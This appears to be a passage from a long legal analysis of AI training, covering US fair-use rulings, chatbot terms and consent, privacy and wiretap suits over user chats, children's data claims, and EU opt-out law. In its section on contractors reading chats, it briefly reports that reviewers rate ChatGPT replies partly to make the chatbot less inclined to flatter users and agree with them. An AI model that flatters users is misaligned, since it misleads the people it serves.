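| Purpose | Developer | Developer | Authors | Developer | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors, slightly | Authors | Authors | ROSS, slightly |
| Amount copied | Developer | Developer | Authors | Developer | Thomson Reuters |
| Market | Developer | Neutral | Authors | Developer, for lack of evidence | Thomson Reuters |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

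### How much a pirated source matters

Anthropic and Meta both trained language models on books taken from some of the same pirate sites, but Anthropic paid $1.5 billion while Meta won summary judgment on its copying. Luck and legal strategy explain part of the difference, but the judges also disagreed about how the source of a copy affects fair use.

Alsup treated piracy as a separate wrong. Under his approach, a court assesses each copy separately, and a later lawful use does not excuse an unlawful acquisition. This works well for a library that the developer keeps indefinitely, because keeping books and training on them are different activities, but less well for a file that exists only for training. Courts in the software cases judged such intermediate copies by their purpose, and Alsup's remark about immediate deletion is hard to reconcile with those decisions.

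Chhabria gave the source much less weight. The plaintiffs had argued that downloading from a shadow library should automatically defeat fair use. He replied that this argument was circular, because fair use determines whether the copying was unlawful. He also refused to treat the downloads separately from the training, because Meta had downloaded the books to train on them. He thought the source could still matter if the downloads had helped the pirates, for instance by bringing them advertising revenue, but the plaintiffs had no evidence of such help.

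The strongest reply to Chhabria is that someone who downloads a book in print has avoided paying for it, whatever she does with the file next. The resulting loss does not depend on any assumption about fair use. But it is small, the price of one copy per title, and would not explain an award of $3,000 per book.

The US Copyright Office took a middle position in its May 2025 report on generative AI training, issued a few weeks before the two California rulings. It concluded that knowing use of pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use "without being determinative." It reasoned that owners have a right to control access to their works, even against people who want to make fair use of them, so unlawful access affects the character of the use. Because the use must be knowing, this would not count against a developer whose crawler picks up a pirated chapter reposted on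 an ordinary website.

On the market factor, the Office agreed with the idea of dilution but admitted that it was "uncharted territory." Chhabria adopted a similar theory. The Office also thought that unlicensed copying should count against developers where they can obtain training licenses, but both judges later disagreed. Courts may consider the Office's views but do not have to follow them.

Behind this dispute is an older one about whether fair use requires good faith. In 1985, the Supreme Court said that fair use presupposes good faith. It ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had printed excerpts of former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs from a manuscript it knew was stolen. But in *Google v. Oracle* in 2021, the Court called skepticism about whether bad faith matters to fair use "justifiable" and quoted the judge Pierre Leval's remark that copyright "is not a privilege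 reserved for the well-behaved." It did not decide the question, so lower courts can still disagree about it.

The Third Circuit could have used ROSS's conduct to decide whether good faith still matters to fair use, but it left the question open. According to a footnote in the opinion, as described by Brinsa, ROSS sought to use the Westlaw login credentials of a law firm that had invested in it, after being told that this violated Westlaw's terms. One employee asked about an account while posing as a lawyer in solo practice, and another used a student account while hiding that he worked for a competitor. The court wrote that, to whatever extent good faith still matters, it counted against ROSS. ROSS would have lost even without the footnote, because its purpose and its effect on the market both counted against it.

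The footnote could still matter for paywalled material. A developer that used someone else's valid password to get past a newspaper's paywall might avoid liability under the DMCA, as the company in the 2004 New York case did, but the newspaper might still cite the same conduct against the developer's fair use defense.

On appeal, Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS did not dispute its responsibility for what LegalEase and the subcontractor had copied. The court therefore did not have to decide when a developer is liable for a data vendor's copying. But a company that buys training data would be unwise to assume that the purchase shields it from liability.

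These views would lead to different results for a developer that downloads a pirated novel, trains on it the same day and deletes the file. Under Alsup's remark, the developer would be liable for the download even though the training was fair. The Copyright Office would count the source against it but might still find fair use overall. Chhabria would judge the download by its purpose, which was training, and the developer would probably win unless the novelist could prove market dilution. If the developer had instead bought the paperback and scanned it, its position would be considerably stronger under the first two approaches but little different under Chhabria's.

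An ordinary web page does not closely match any of these cases. The woman who blogged about her brother's stroke let everyone read the post for free, so a crawler that copies it does not avoid a purchase or support a pirate site. That means Alsup's ruling on the pirated library would not help her, and she would also have to overcome his ruling on training. In principle, dilution is a better theory for her, but she would need to show that AI-written text reduces the market for her blog, which may not earn anything. A news publisher that sells advertising and licenses its archive has a much more promising claim.

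### User conversations

None of the three courts considered whether a developer may train on its users' conversations. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* concerned published books. ROSS's memos were private documents, but ROSS had commissioned them as training material, and the dispute was over the published headnotes they drew on. The books and headnotes belonged to third parties rather than to the developers or their users. The *Bartz* settlement does not cover user conversations either.

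The courts' reasoning about books would apply only partly to private conversations. A user who types a paragraph into a chatbot sends the developer a copy herself, so the acquisition is lawful and Alsup's objection to piracy does not apply. Training on the paragraph would probably be as transformative as training on a book. The second factor, the nature of the work, would favor the user somewhat more than it favored the authors, because her text is unpublished. Under the fourth factor, market harm, most chats have no market for training to harm, but a novelist's unpublished manuscript pasted into a chat may have one.

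If the user had switched off training and the developer used her text anyway, she could cite the footnote in *ROSS* to argue that breaking a condition of access is bad faith. The argument would be modest because the court relied so little on the footnote. For the typical chat, then, a developer might have a better fair use defense than it has for a novel, even though the user expected far more privacy than the novelist did. Copyright law measures harm mainly by lost sales and licenses, and people usually lose neither when their medical details end up in a training set.

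## What users agree to when they type into a chatbot

AI developers usually have no agreement with the novelists whose books they train on, but they nearly always have one with the users whose chats they train on, because users accept the terms when they open an account. Those terms license the users' words under copyright law and, separately, serve as evidence that users consented to the company's use of any personal information in them. Users rarely contest the license, but several suits filed in 2026 dispute that users consented.

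### Who owns a prompt

Whoever writes an original prompt owns the copyright in it, just as a blogger owns the copyright in her post. Many prompts, such as a request to convert 40 miles to kilometers, are too short or routine to be copyrighted. A user who pastes in a colleague's report gains no rights in it, so she cannot license it.

Developers' terms let them use what users type without taking ownership of it. Under the consumer terms that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025, users kept whatever rights they had in their prompts, and the company assigned them whatever rights it had in the replies. The company could use the prompts and replies to provide and improve its services, which included training unless the user had opted out. Under Google's and Meta's general terms, users granted the company a worldwide, royalty-free license to copy and modify what they submitted.

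The licenses that users grant to chatbot developers are non-exclusive, so a woman who types a paragraph about her brother's stroke can still publish it or sell it to a magazine. She gives up only the right to sue the developer for copying that the license covers.

### Defaults, opt-outs and retention

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined what six US developers tell their users about training. The Stanford team chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of an industry group for leading AI companies. They collected each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links, then opened an account with each chatbot to collect the notices shown to new users. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, mainly against the requirements of California's privacy act, and a second team member checked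 each coding.

According to the study, all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. Anthropic was the exception until it switched in September 2025. The table gives the findings for four of the companies.

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) | Meta (Meta AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on consumer chats by default | Yes | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes | Yes |
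| Way to opt out | Yes | Yes | Yes, but poorly explained | None specified |
| How long it keeps chats | Some indefinitely | 30 days after an opt-out, otherwise five years | 18 months by default, three years if a person reviewed them | As long as Meta considers necessary |
| Policy describes human review for training | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| Users aged 13 to 17 | Allowed, and probably trained on | Not allowed | Allowed, trained on only if they opt in | Allowed, and probably trained on |

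A study of policies can show only what companies disclose. When a policy didn't mention training, King and colleagues inferred that it probably happens, which is reasonable when a company has a strong incentive to train, but isn't proof. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot itself because the written policies did not mention AI training. The paper's text also says that Google offers no clear way to opt out and that Amazon accepts users from the age of 13, but its summary table contradicts both claims.

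The study's main finding has held up. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported training on user data in their 2026 disclosures under the EU's AI Act.

The opt-out has limits too. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could still train on an entire conversation from a user who had opted out if that user sent feedback about it, such as a thumbs-down. Anthropic could also train on chats that its systems flagged for safety review. According to the study, every developer also appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

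Business customers get better terms. OpenAI told organizations it would not train on their data unless they opted in, and King and colleagues found that companies typically exclude business customers' data from training. Access through an API, the interface that lets other companies build a model into their own software, usually came with similar protection. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said they did not train on API data by default. Google made that promise for its paid Gemini API but reserved the right to use what people sent through the free version.

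When an employee pastes a contract into her company's ChatGPT account, OpenAI may have promised not to train on it, but in her personal account she has to find the opt-out setting herself. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system and recommend that the law make training opt-in for consumers too.

### When accepting terms counts as consent

Consent is permission for a particular act. Contract law and privacy law test for it differently, so a single click can count as consent under one but not the other.

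Contract law judges agreement by outward behavior. As on other websites, a chatbot's terms usually bind a user who clicks to accept them, even if she never reads them. Otherwise, anyone could escape a contract by refusing to read it. But the developer must give adequate notice of the terms. In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to send a privacy suit against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, to the Texas courts named in its terms. According to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*, the judge found that neither Grok's sign-up screen nor its chat screen gave reasonably conspicuous notice of those terms. The ruling concerned only where the case would be heard, but a clause permitting training would presumably fail for the same reason if the user never had proper notice of the terms containing it.

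Courts deciding privacy claims look at what the user agreed to. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), users of Google's Chrome browser complained that it sent their browsing data to Google even though they had not turned on syncing with a Google account. The trial judge held that Google's general privacy policy had disclosed the practice. The federal appeals court for California and other western states said the judge should instead have asked whether a reasonable user who read Google's disclosures, including a Chrome notice suggesting that the data would not be sent, would have understood that she was consenting to this collection.

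Under that test, a chatbot user could consent to one practice but not another. Suppose the woman with the paragraph about the stroke signs up for a chatbot, clicks "Continue" beneath a clear link to the terms, and leaves the training setting on. She has probably made a contract. Her case against training is weak if the company plainly discloses in that setting that it trains on her chats. She has a stronger case against a contractor reading her paragraph, or an advertising company receiving it, if the only warning was a general phrase about "service providers" in a linked document.

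Developers can fairly say that they do more to inform users than many online businesses do. OpenAI labels its setting "Improve the model for everyone" and states beneath it that the company will use the user's content to train its models. Someone who sees that statement and leaves the setting on has made a choice, even if she gave it little thought.

King and colleagues reply that most people never see the opt-out setting. Users seldom change defaults, especially when the setting has no visible effect on the product. The researchers also had to read six documents, including four FAQ pages, to learn OpenAI's practices, and they found important facts in the secondary pages that were missing from the main policy. Companies usually email customers about major changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary pages. King and colleagues also object to the wording of OpenAI's switch,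 which they think tries to make users feel guilty by presenting a refusal to share data as unhelpful to others.

The objection to defaults is a strong policy argument but a weaker legal one under current US law, which generally lets a company act by default if it gives adequate notice. European law is stricter about what counts as consent, although companies there can sometimes rely on grounds other than consent. The objection to scattered documents is stronger in a US court, because under *Calhoun* the judge must consider what a reasonable user would have understood from all the disclosures together.

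### Wiretap statutes and the missing eavesdropper

Most lawsuits over chats rely on laws written for telephones. The federal wiretap law, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), bans intercepting the contents of a communication. An interception is normally lawful if one party consents, unless its purpose is to commit a crime or tort.

The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) of 1967 is stricter. Section 631 bans reading a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved, or helping someone else do so. Section 632 bans recording a confidential communication without everyone's consent. A plaintiff can claim $5,000 per violation without proving financial loss.

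Neither law fits a complaint about training well. The developer is the other party to the chat, and a party is not ordinarily treated as eavesdropping on its own conversation. Training also happens later, on stored text rather than messages in transit. Section 632 does apply to parties, but California courts have often held that typed messages are not confidential under the statute, because the sender knows the recipient will have a written copy.

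Plaintiffs therefore look for an outsider who received the message as it was sent. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), that outsider was an AI company whose voice assistant took a customer's call to order a Domino's pizza and allegedly recorded her name, address and card details. The plaintiff alleged that ConverseNow used such recordings for its own benefit as well as for Domino's. The law firm Duane Morris reports that Judge Susan Illston let claims under both sections of CIPA go ahead.

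Courts often treat a vendor that merely records calls for a client like the client's own tape recorder. If the vendor can use the calls for itself, for example to train AI models, it looks more like a separate listener. A shop that adds a chatbot to its website therefore takes less risk if the developer has promised not to train on the shop's conversations.

In November 2025, a federal court in San Diego allowed claims under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) against Invoca, whose software records customer calls and analyzes them with AI. But the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) surveyed the first rulings on generative AI and privacy and found decisions for both plaintiffs and defendants and no clear rule.

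### Queries sent to Meta and Google

In May 2026, Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user from San Diego, filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in the same federal court. She alleges that OpenAI disclosed her queries about her health and finances to Meta and Google. The suit is about advertising technology rather than training, but OpenAI's defense depends on the same terms.

Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI placed the Facebook Pixel, a piece of tracking code from Meta, on ChatGPT's website. When a user loaded a page, the code allegedly made her browser send Meta a copy of its request to ChatGPT at the same moment, along with other data. If she was logged in to Facebook, her browser also sent a cookie containing her Facebook ID, which anyone can use to look up her profile. Couture makes similar allegations about Google's code.

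This version of events avoids both problems with the wiretap theory. Meta and Google were not parties to the chat, and they allegedly received the information while it was in transit. Couture accuses OpenAI of helping them intercept it. She also claims that the disclosure violated her right to privacy under California's constitution and common law.

OpenAI's main defense is consent. In its first motion to dismiss, filed in July and quoted by Marketing Edge, the company argued that anyone who typed a prompt or created an account was "on notice" of its terms and privacy policy, and that the plaintiff, Couture, had agreed to the disclosure of information about her use of ChatGPT, "including her query topics." She then amended her complaint, and OpenAI filed a second motion on August 19. According to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026), OpenAI also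 argued that she had accepted Facebook's and Google's terms, which disclose their data practices, and that ordinary website analytics are not eavesdropping.

In its second motion, OpenAI described the consent more broadly. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued its terms tell users it may disclose "their prompts," and not only the topics, to third parties.

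Couture's amended complaint cites OpenAI's own marketing against the company. OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult each day, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026). OpenAI replied that its policies allow it to send prompts on any subject, including health, to vendors and service providers.

That reply may be enough for contract law, but it is less convincing under *Calhoun*. A reasonable user might take "vendor" to mean a company that stores data or processes payments for OpenAI, not the owner of a social network where she has an account under her real name. OpenAI's cookie policy is more specific and lists tools from both Google and Meta. According to the newsletter p4sc4l, the plaintiff argues that a general notice of this kind is not informed consent to disclosing the substance of a chat. How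 much the code transmitted will also matter, since a page address or a topic label reveals much less than a full prompt.

Two other 2026 rulings on Meta's Pixel suggest that the outcome will depend on such details. In June, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a CIPA claim against Express Scripts, an online pharmacy. Bloomberg Government's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiff had adequately alleged that Meta collected health information without consent. A suit over Pixel code on the California Department of Motor Vehicles website failed because the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta received anything personal or embarrassing, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*. If Couture can show that Meta could connect her name to a question about her health, her case will be much more like the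 one against Express Scripts.

### Contractors who read chats

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. They rate and criticize the chatbot's replies, partly to make it less inclined to flatter users and agree with them. Some of the chats contain sensitive personal information. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal details first, but it acknowledged that some get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

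Removing names from a conversation offers limited protection. If a woman tells a chatbot that her brother collapsed while giving a speech at her wedding, a reviewer who was at the wedding would know who he was.

Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over the practice. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats are, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A claim that a company misled its customers avoids the difficulty with wiretap law because it does not depend on whether the contractors read the chats in transit or weeks later.

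OpenAI has a substantial response to concerns about consent. King and colleagues found that its policies already discussed human review in 2025 and warned users not to enter personal information they would not want others to see, which is much more specific than a reference to vendors. But few people seem to have noticed these disclosures. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations. The warning also fits poorly with a product that people use as a therapist or friend, since sharing personal details is often the whole point of those conversations.

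The plaintiffs may also quote OpenAI's own description of chats as private. When news publishers in the New York copyright litigation sought a sample of 20 million chats, OpenAI (2025) objected that these were "private ChatGPT user conversations" and that disclosing them would invade users' privacy. A spokesperson for *The New York Times* answered that OpenAI's terms let it train on chats and disclose them in litigation, according to MediaPost. The company's positions are not strictly contradictory, since a patient can let a hospital's billing contractor see her file and still object if the hospital gives it to a newspaper. But insisting in one court that chats are private makes it harder for OpenAI to argue in another that users knew how many people might read them.

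### Children who click "Continue"

On October 13, 2026, a mother in Hawaii sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son. The complaint alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to draw personal information out of children and then trained its models on it. The girl began with questions about dinner and homework, according to *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026). She later allegedly uploaded selfies out of worry about acne and asked what weight was normal for her age.

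OpenAI's terms exclude children under 13 and require a parent's permission for anyone under 18. The complaint alleges that a child can still open an account by giving a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking "Continue," and that OpenAI never contacts the parent.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) sets out the plaintiffs' legal theory, which rests on two California statutes. Under the first, a minor's statement that a parent has consented does not count as the parent's consent. The second, section 6701 of the Family Code, bars minors from delegating a power or making contracts about personal property not in their immediate possession. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT's terms are void under section 6701.

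Under California law, a minor can make most ordinary contracts, and they remain valid unless she cancels them. A void contract, by contrast, never existed. If the plaintiffs are right that OpenAI's terms are void for minors, OpenAI has never had permission from any user under 18 in the proposed class, which goes back to November 2022. The clause that sends disputes to private arbitration would be void too. The plaintiffs also argue that it makes no difference if a child lied about her age.

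They call the application of these laws to an AI company "straightforward," which seems optimistic. In *C.M.D. v. Facebook* (2014), a federal judge in the same district rejected a similar argument from teenagers who said that section 6701 voided their permission for Facebook to use their names and pictures in ads. The plaintiffs here will have to explain why a chat is different. One possible reason is that a child permanently loses control of the data once a model has trained on it. The rule on parental consent may help them more, because OpenAI's own terms require that consent.

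Bot Mutiny described the complaint a day after it was filed, when OpenAI had not answered it. The plaintiffs want the court to declare the terms void and award each child a stake in OpenAI, or the stake's cash value, in proportion to the number of tokens that child typed.

The next day, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company misled the public, and parents in particular, about ChatGPT's safety. They also allege that it collected and used children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI disputes the allegations and points to the age-specific protections it introduced in August.

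Some of OpenAI's competitors have avoided part of this risk. King and colleagues found that Microsoft did not train Copilot on data from logged-in users under 18 and that Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. But an opt-in from a teenager rather than a parent would not satisfy the Hawaii plaintiffs.

### Why users rarely claim copyright infringement

Users have brought privacy claims over AI training since at least 2023, when a group sued OpenAI over both scraped data and information from its own products. Fortune (2023) reported that the suit combined wiretap and anti-hacking claims with invasion of privacy, larceny and unjust enrichment. Suits over chats seldom include copyright claims, because users have licensed the text, have almost certainly not registered it and have rarely lost a sale. Copyright also would not cover the facts that users most want to keep private,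 such as a diagnosis or a debt.

A wiretap claim under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) doesn't require copyright registration and allows fixed damages for each violation. It also suits a class action better than a copyright claim does, because the lawyers don't have to prove that each of several million people wrote something original.

Privacy plaintiffs still have to identify what the company did with their data, which is difficult from outside the company. In July 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit alleging that Google had used its Gemini assistant to track people's private email, chats and video calls. The plaintiffs had not given enough detail about what data Google accessed, according to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*. The judge allowed them to try again.

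A suit against LinkedIn in January 2025 ended even faster. Alessandro De La Torre, who paid for a Premium account, alleged that the company had shared subscribers' private messages with other businesses to train AI. He relied largely on the timing of two changes, a setting for AI training that LinkedIn quietly added in August 2024 and a privacy policy it rewrote the following month to mention such training. He sued for breach of contract, unfair competition and violation of the federal Stored Communications Act, which restricts when a messaging service may disclose the contents of stored messages. Nine days after filing, he withdrew the case because LinkedIn had shown his lawyers evidence that it had not trained on private messages.

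De La Torre's suspicion was understandable, since subscribers could not tell from the new policy which of their data LinkedIn was using. But an unclear or late disclosure does not prove that the company did what users fear. Regulators can act on the change in terms alone, while a private plaintiff usually needs evidence that the company used her data.

### Whether a chat is confidential

The terms can also affect users in cases unrelated to AI training. *United States v. Heppner* was a fraud prosecution in New York of Bradley Heppner, a financial executive. After learning that he was under investigation, he used Claude to prepare documents about his possible defense and later gave them to his lawyers. Federal agents found the documents when they searched his home. Heppner argued that the documents fell under attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications between clients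 and their lawyers out of evidence.

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect Heppner's chats with Claude, because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. Rakoff also held that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collects prompts and replies, may train on them and may disclose them to others, including government authorities. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff rejected a claim under the work-product rule, which protects materials prepared for litigation, because Heppner had acted on his own initiative.

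Rakoff's reading of the policy resembles OpenAI's argument in *Couture* that a user who accepted terms allowing disclosure cannot complain that the chat was private. But privilege is an exceptional protection that people lose easily, and losing it does not permit a company to use the text however it likes. Heppner could fail to keep his chats from prosecutors and still have a claim against Anthropic if it had published them.

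The result might be different for a lawyer using a business account under a contract that promises confidentiality and forbids training. An ordinary consumer who switched off training would remove only one of the reasons Rakoff gave, because the developer would still receive the chat and its policy would still allow disclosure to the government.

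## Opt-outs for authors and users in Europe

European law gives authors and chatbot users a statutory right to refuse AI training on their work or conversations. Under EU copyright law, an author can reserve her rights in a work, which removes it from an exception that would otherwise let developers copy it. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person can object when a company uses information about her. In the United States, a blogger's ability to keep her posts out of training depends on how a court weighs fair use, and a chatbot user's depends mostly on the settings the developer offers.

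| | Author's reservation of rights | Person's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive | Article 21 of the GDPR |
| Who can use it | The rights holder, often a publisher | Anyone whose data a company uses on the basis of legitimate interest |
| Form | Machine-readable, for online content | A request to the company, with reasons specific to the person unless the company waives them |
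| Timing | Before the developer copies the work | At any time, but preferably before training |
| Data already used | Earlier copies usually stay lawful | The company must normally stop using the data and delete it, but an existing model may stay in service |

### The text and data mining exception

Text and data mining is the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, trends and other information. The 2019 directive contains two exceptions for it. Article 3 lets research organizations copy works for scientific research, and authors cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including a commercial AI developer, copy a work for mining without paying the author, provided that they have lawful access to the work and the rights holder has not expressly reserved the use.

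A European developer can check both conditions before copying, whereas a US court decides on fair use only afterward. Under Article 4, the burden also shifts to the author, because not opting out counts as permission.

AI training appears to count as text and data mining under Article 4, because the definition is broad and adjusting weights to predict the next token is one way of extracting patterns from text. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 reservations, which would make little sense if the article did not apply to training. EU courts have consistently treated training as mining, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*. Some rights holders argue that legislators in 2019 were thinking of software that extracts facts from text, such as drug interactions from medical papers, and not of models that learn to write.

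The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has yet to rule on the point. In its first generative AI case, *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian company that runs news portals sued Google, alleging that Google used its articles to train the Gemini chatbot and to answer users' questions. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

Before the judges rule, an Advocate General of the Court gives them an independent, non-binding opinion, which they often follow. On November 3, 2026, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges not to answer the training questions. He saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. Like Company had also sued under a right that protects press publishers against the "online use" of their publications, but in his view training is not an online use.

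Szpunar answered the questions anyway, in case the judges disagreed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) reports that, in his view, the mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works. He also applied the three-step test, which requires an exception to cover a special case, not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably harm the rights holder. He concluded that the test did not call for a narrower reading of the mining exception. But he warned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions were provisional, so developers should not treat them as settled law.

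Szpunar gave more attention to retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches a web page when a user asks a question and uses it to write the answer. A chatbot's developer can infringe the press publishers' right if the chatbot gets around a paywall or similar barrier, or if the answer copies an article's expression so recognizably that the user no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. The only example Like Company gave was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary described a 25-meter pool that the article never mentioned. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Szpunar thought this answer probably did not infringe.

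The judges are still deliberating. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticizes the opinion for assuming that publishers can bargain with AI companies, though no competition authority has found that they can. The objection matters for opt-outs generally, because opting out earns a publisher money only if a developer would rather pay for the articles than do without them. A developer is unlikely to make that choice for a small regional news site.

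### What counts as a reservation

The directive says a rights holder should reserve her rights "in an appropriate manner," such as by machine-readable means for online content. It does not say which methods count as machine-readable. A robots.txt file clearly counts, but a sentence in a website's terms may not.

The German photographer Robert Kneschke tested the second possibility by suing LAION, a nonprofit that had published a free dataset of links to almost six billion images with their descriptions. LAION had downloaded one of Kneschke's photos from a stock agency's website to check that the image matched its description. The agency's terms, written in ordinary English, banned automated programs from downloading its content.

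LAION won in the Regional Court of Hamburg in September 2024 under the exception for scientific research. As translated in *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025), the court held that building a dataset to give away is non-commercial, even if companies later use it. It did not need to decide whether the agency's terms were machine-readable, but it leaned toward finding that they were, because AI can now understand ordinary language.

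On December 10, 2025, Hamburg's Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal. It agreed with the lower court about the research exception but disagreed about the terms, finding that a reservation in plain language was not enough, heise online's *AI Training* reports. The court was not satisfied that software in 2021, when LAION copied the photo, could reliably find and act on such a sentence. Kneschke has taken the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, where Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists it as pending.

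Under the research exception, a nonprofit can copy works whose authors have opted out and then hand the dataset to companies. This loophole is limited in LAION's case because LAION distributed links rather than images. A company that trains on the dataset has to download each picture itself, so it has to rely on Article 4, and the author's opt-out applies again. A research group that distributed full copies would raise a harder problem.

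Courts elsewhere disagree about the form an opt-out must take. In *DPG Media v. HowardsHome* (2024), an Amsterdam court considered a news aggregator's reuse of publishers' feeds. The court required a machine-readable opt-out, such as metadata or tags, according to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025). A Danish court accepted text in a policy on a public web page, according to the Spanish law firm Garrigues. The same written terms might therefore count as an opt-out in Denmark but not in the Netherlands.

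Szpunar's approach could reconcile most of these rulings. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he accepts robots.txt, including Google's separate label for refusing AI training, and would also accept website terms if current crawlers can reliably understand them. Under that test, the Hamburg appeals court could be right about 2021 even if the lower court is right about today. The developer of a leading language model would find it awkward to argue in 2026 that its software cannot understand the words "no AI training," but it could still argue that analyzing the terms of millions of sites costs far more than reading a short file in a standard place.

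For now, robots.txt is the safest choice for an author who has her own site, but it covers only that site and not copies of her posts elsewhere. Kneschke, for example, could not have edited the agency's file. Robots.txt also traditionally names crawlers one at a time, so an author must add each new bot.

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are working on the second weakness. On October 30, 2026, they each said they would honor a shared robots.txt signal called `__usage_ai-training`, which an Anthropic employee had proposed that day to the IETF, an internet standards body. A site owner adds a group of rules under that name and lists the pages to exclude. Existing rules do not count as a shared preference, even if they block every bot (Sasson 2026, *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*). None of the three had started honoring the signal at the time. OpenAI promises to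 implement it "in the coming months" and calls the effort voluntary (*Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*).

Although the signal is voluntary, it may have legal force in Europe. If a court accepts it as machine-readable, a developer that ignores it will lose the protection of Article 4, even if the developer never agreed to respect it. In the US, Judge Stein gave robots.txt no such force under the DMCA. The new signal covers only training, so a publisher who also wants to keep her articles out of chatbot answers needs other rules.

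### Works already in a model

If a developer lawfully copies a work in May and the author opts out in June, the copy remains lawful. Article 4 of the directive lets the developer keep it for as long as it needs it for mining. It is less clear whether the developer may use that copy to train another model in July. Training involves making new copies, and the author can argue that her opt-out applies to them. The developer would answer that the directive lets it keep its copies for exactly this purpose.

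The legal position changes if the model has memorized the work. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on its main copyright claims.

The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that this was itself a reproduction. OpenAI had argued that the model only reflects what it learned from the training data as a whole. The judges replied that a model contains a copy if a user can extract the lyrics, even though the text is stored only as probabilities spread across many numbers. They also held OpenAI, rather than the users who asked for the lyrics, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's replies.

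The court found that Article 4 did not protect OpenAI. It read the exception as covering copies a developer makes to analyze a work, such as those in the training dataset, and reasoned that a copy that remains in the finished model serves no further analysis. On this reasoning, songwriters can object to a memorized lyric even if they never opted out. The ruling was open to appeal, and it would not help a blogger whose posts the model cannot reproduce.

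A week earlier, a judge in London had reached an apparently opposite conclusion. Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the British developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, over the use of its photos. Getty could not prove that the training had taken place in Britain, and it dropped its claim over the training during the trial. That claim might otherwise have been easier to win than in Germany, because UK law had no text and data mining exception for commercial developers.

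Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as software, but rejected the claim because Stable Diffusion's weights do not store the photos. Getty won only a limited trademark ruling about early versions that had put imitations of its watermarks on some images. The court later allowed Getty to appeal on the question of infringing copies.

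The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA showed that ChatGPT could return the lyrics, whereas Getty did not claim that the model held its photos. The US Copyright Office makes a similar distinction for memorized text. In Britain, though, a developer can avoid a claim over training by training abroad. The EU has tried to prevent this through the AI Act, whose preamble says that developers selling models in the EU should respect authors' reservations wherever they train. The preamble guides interpretation but does not bind like an article, and an individual author cannot simply sue for infringement under the Act.

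### Legitimate interest and the right to object

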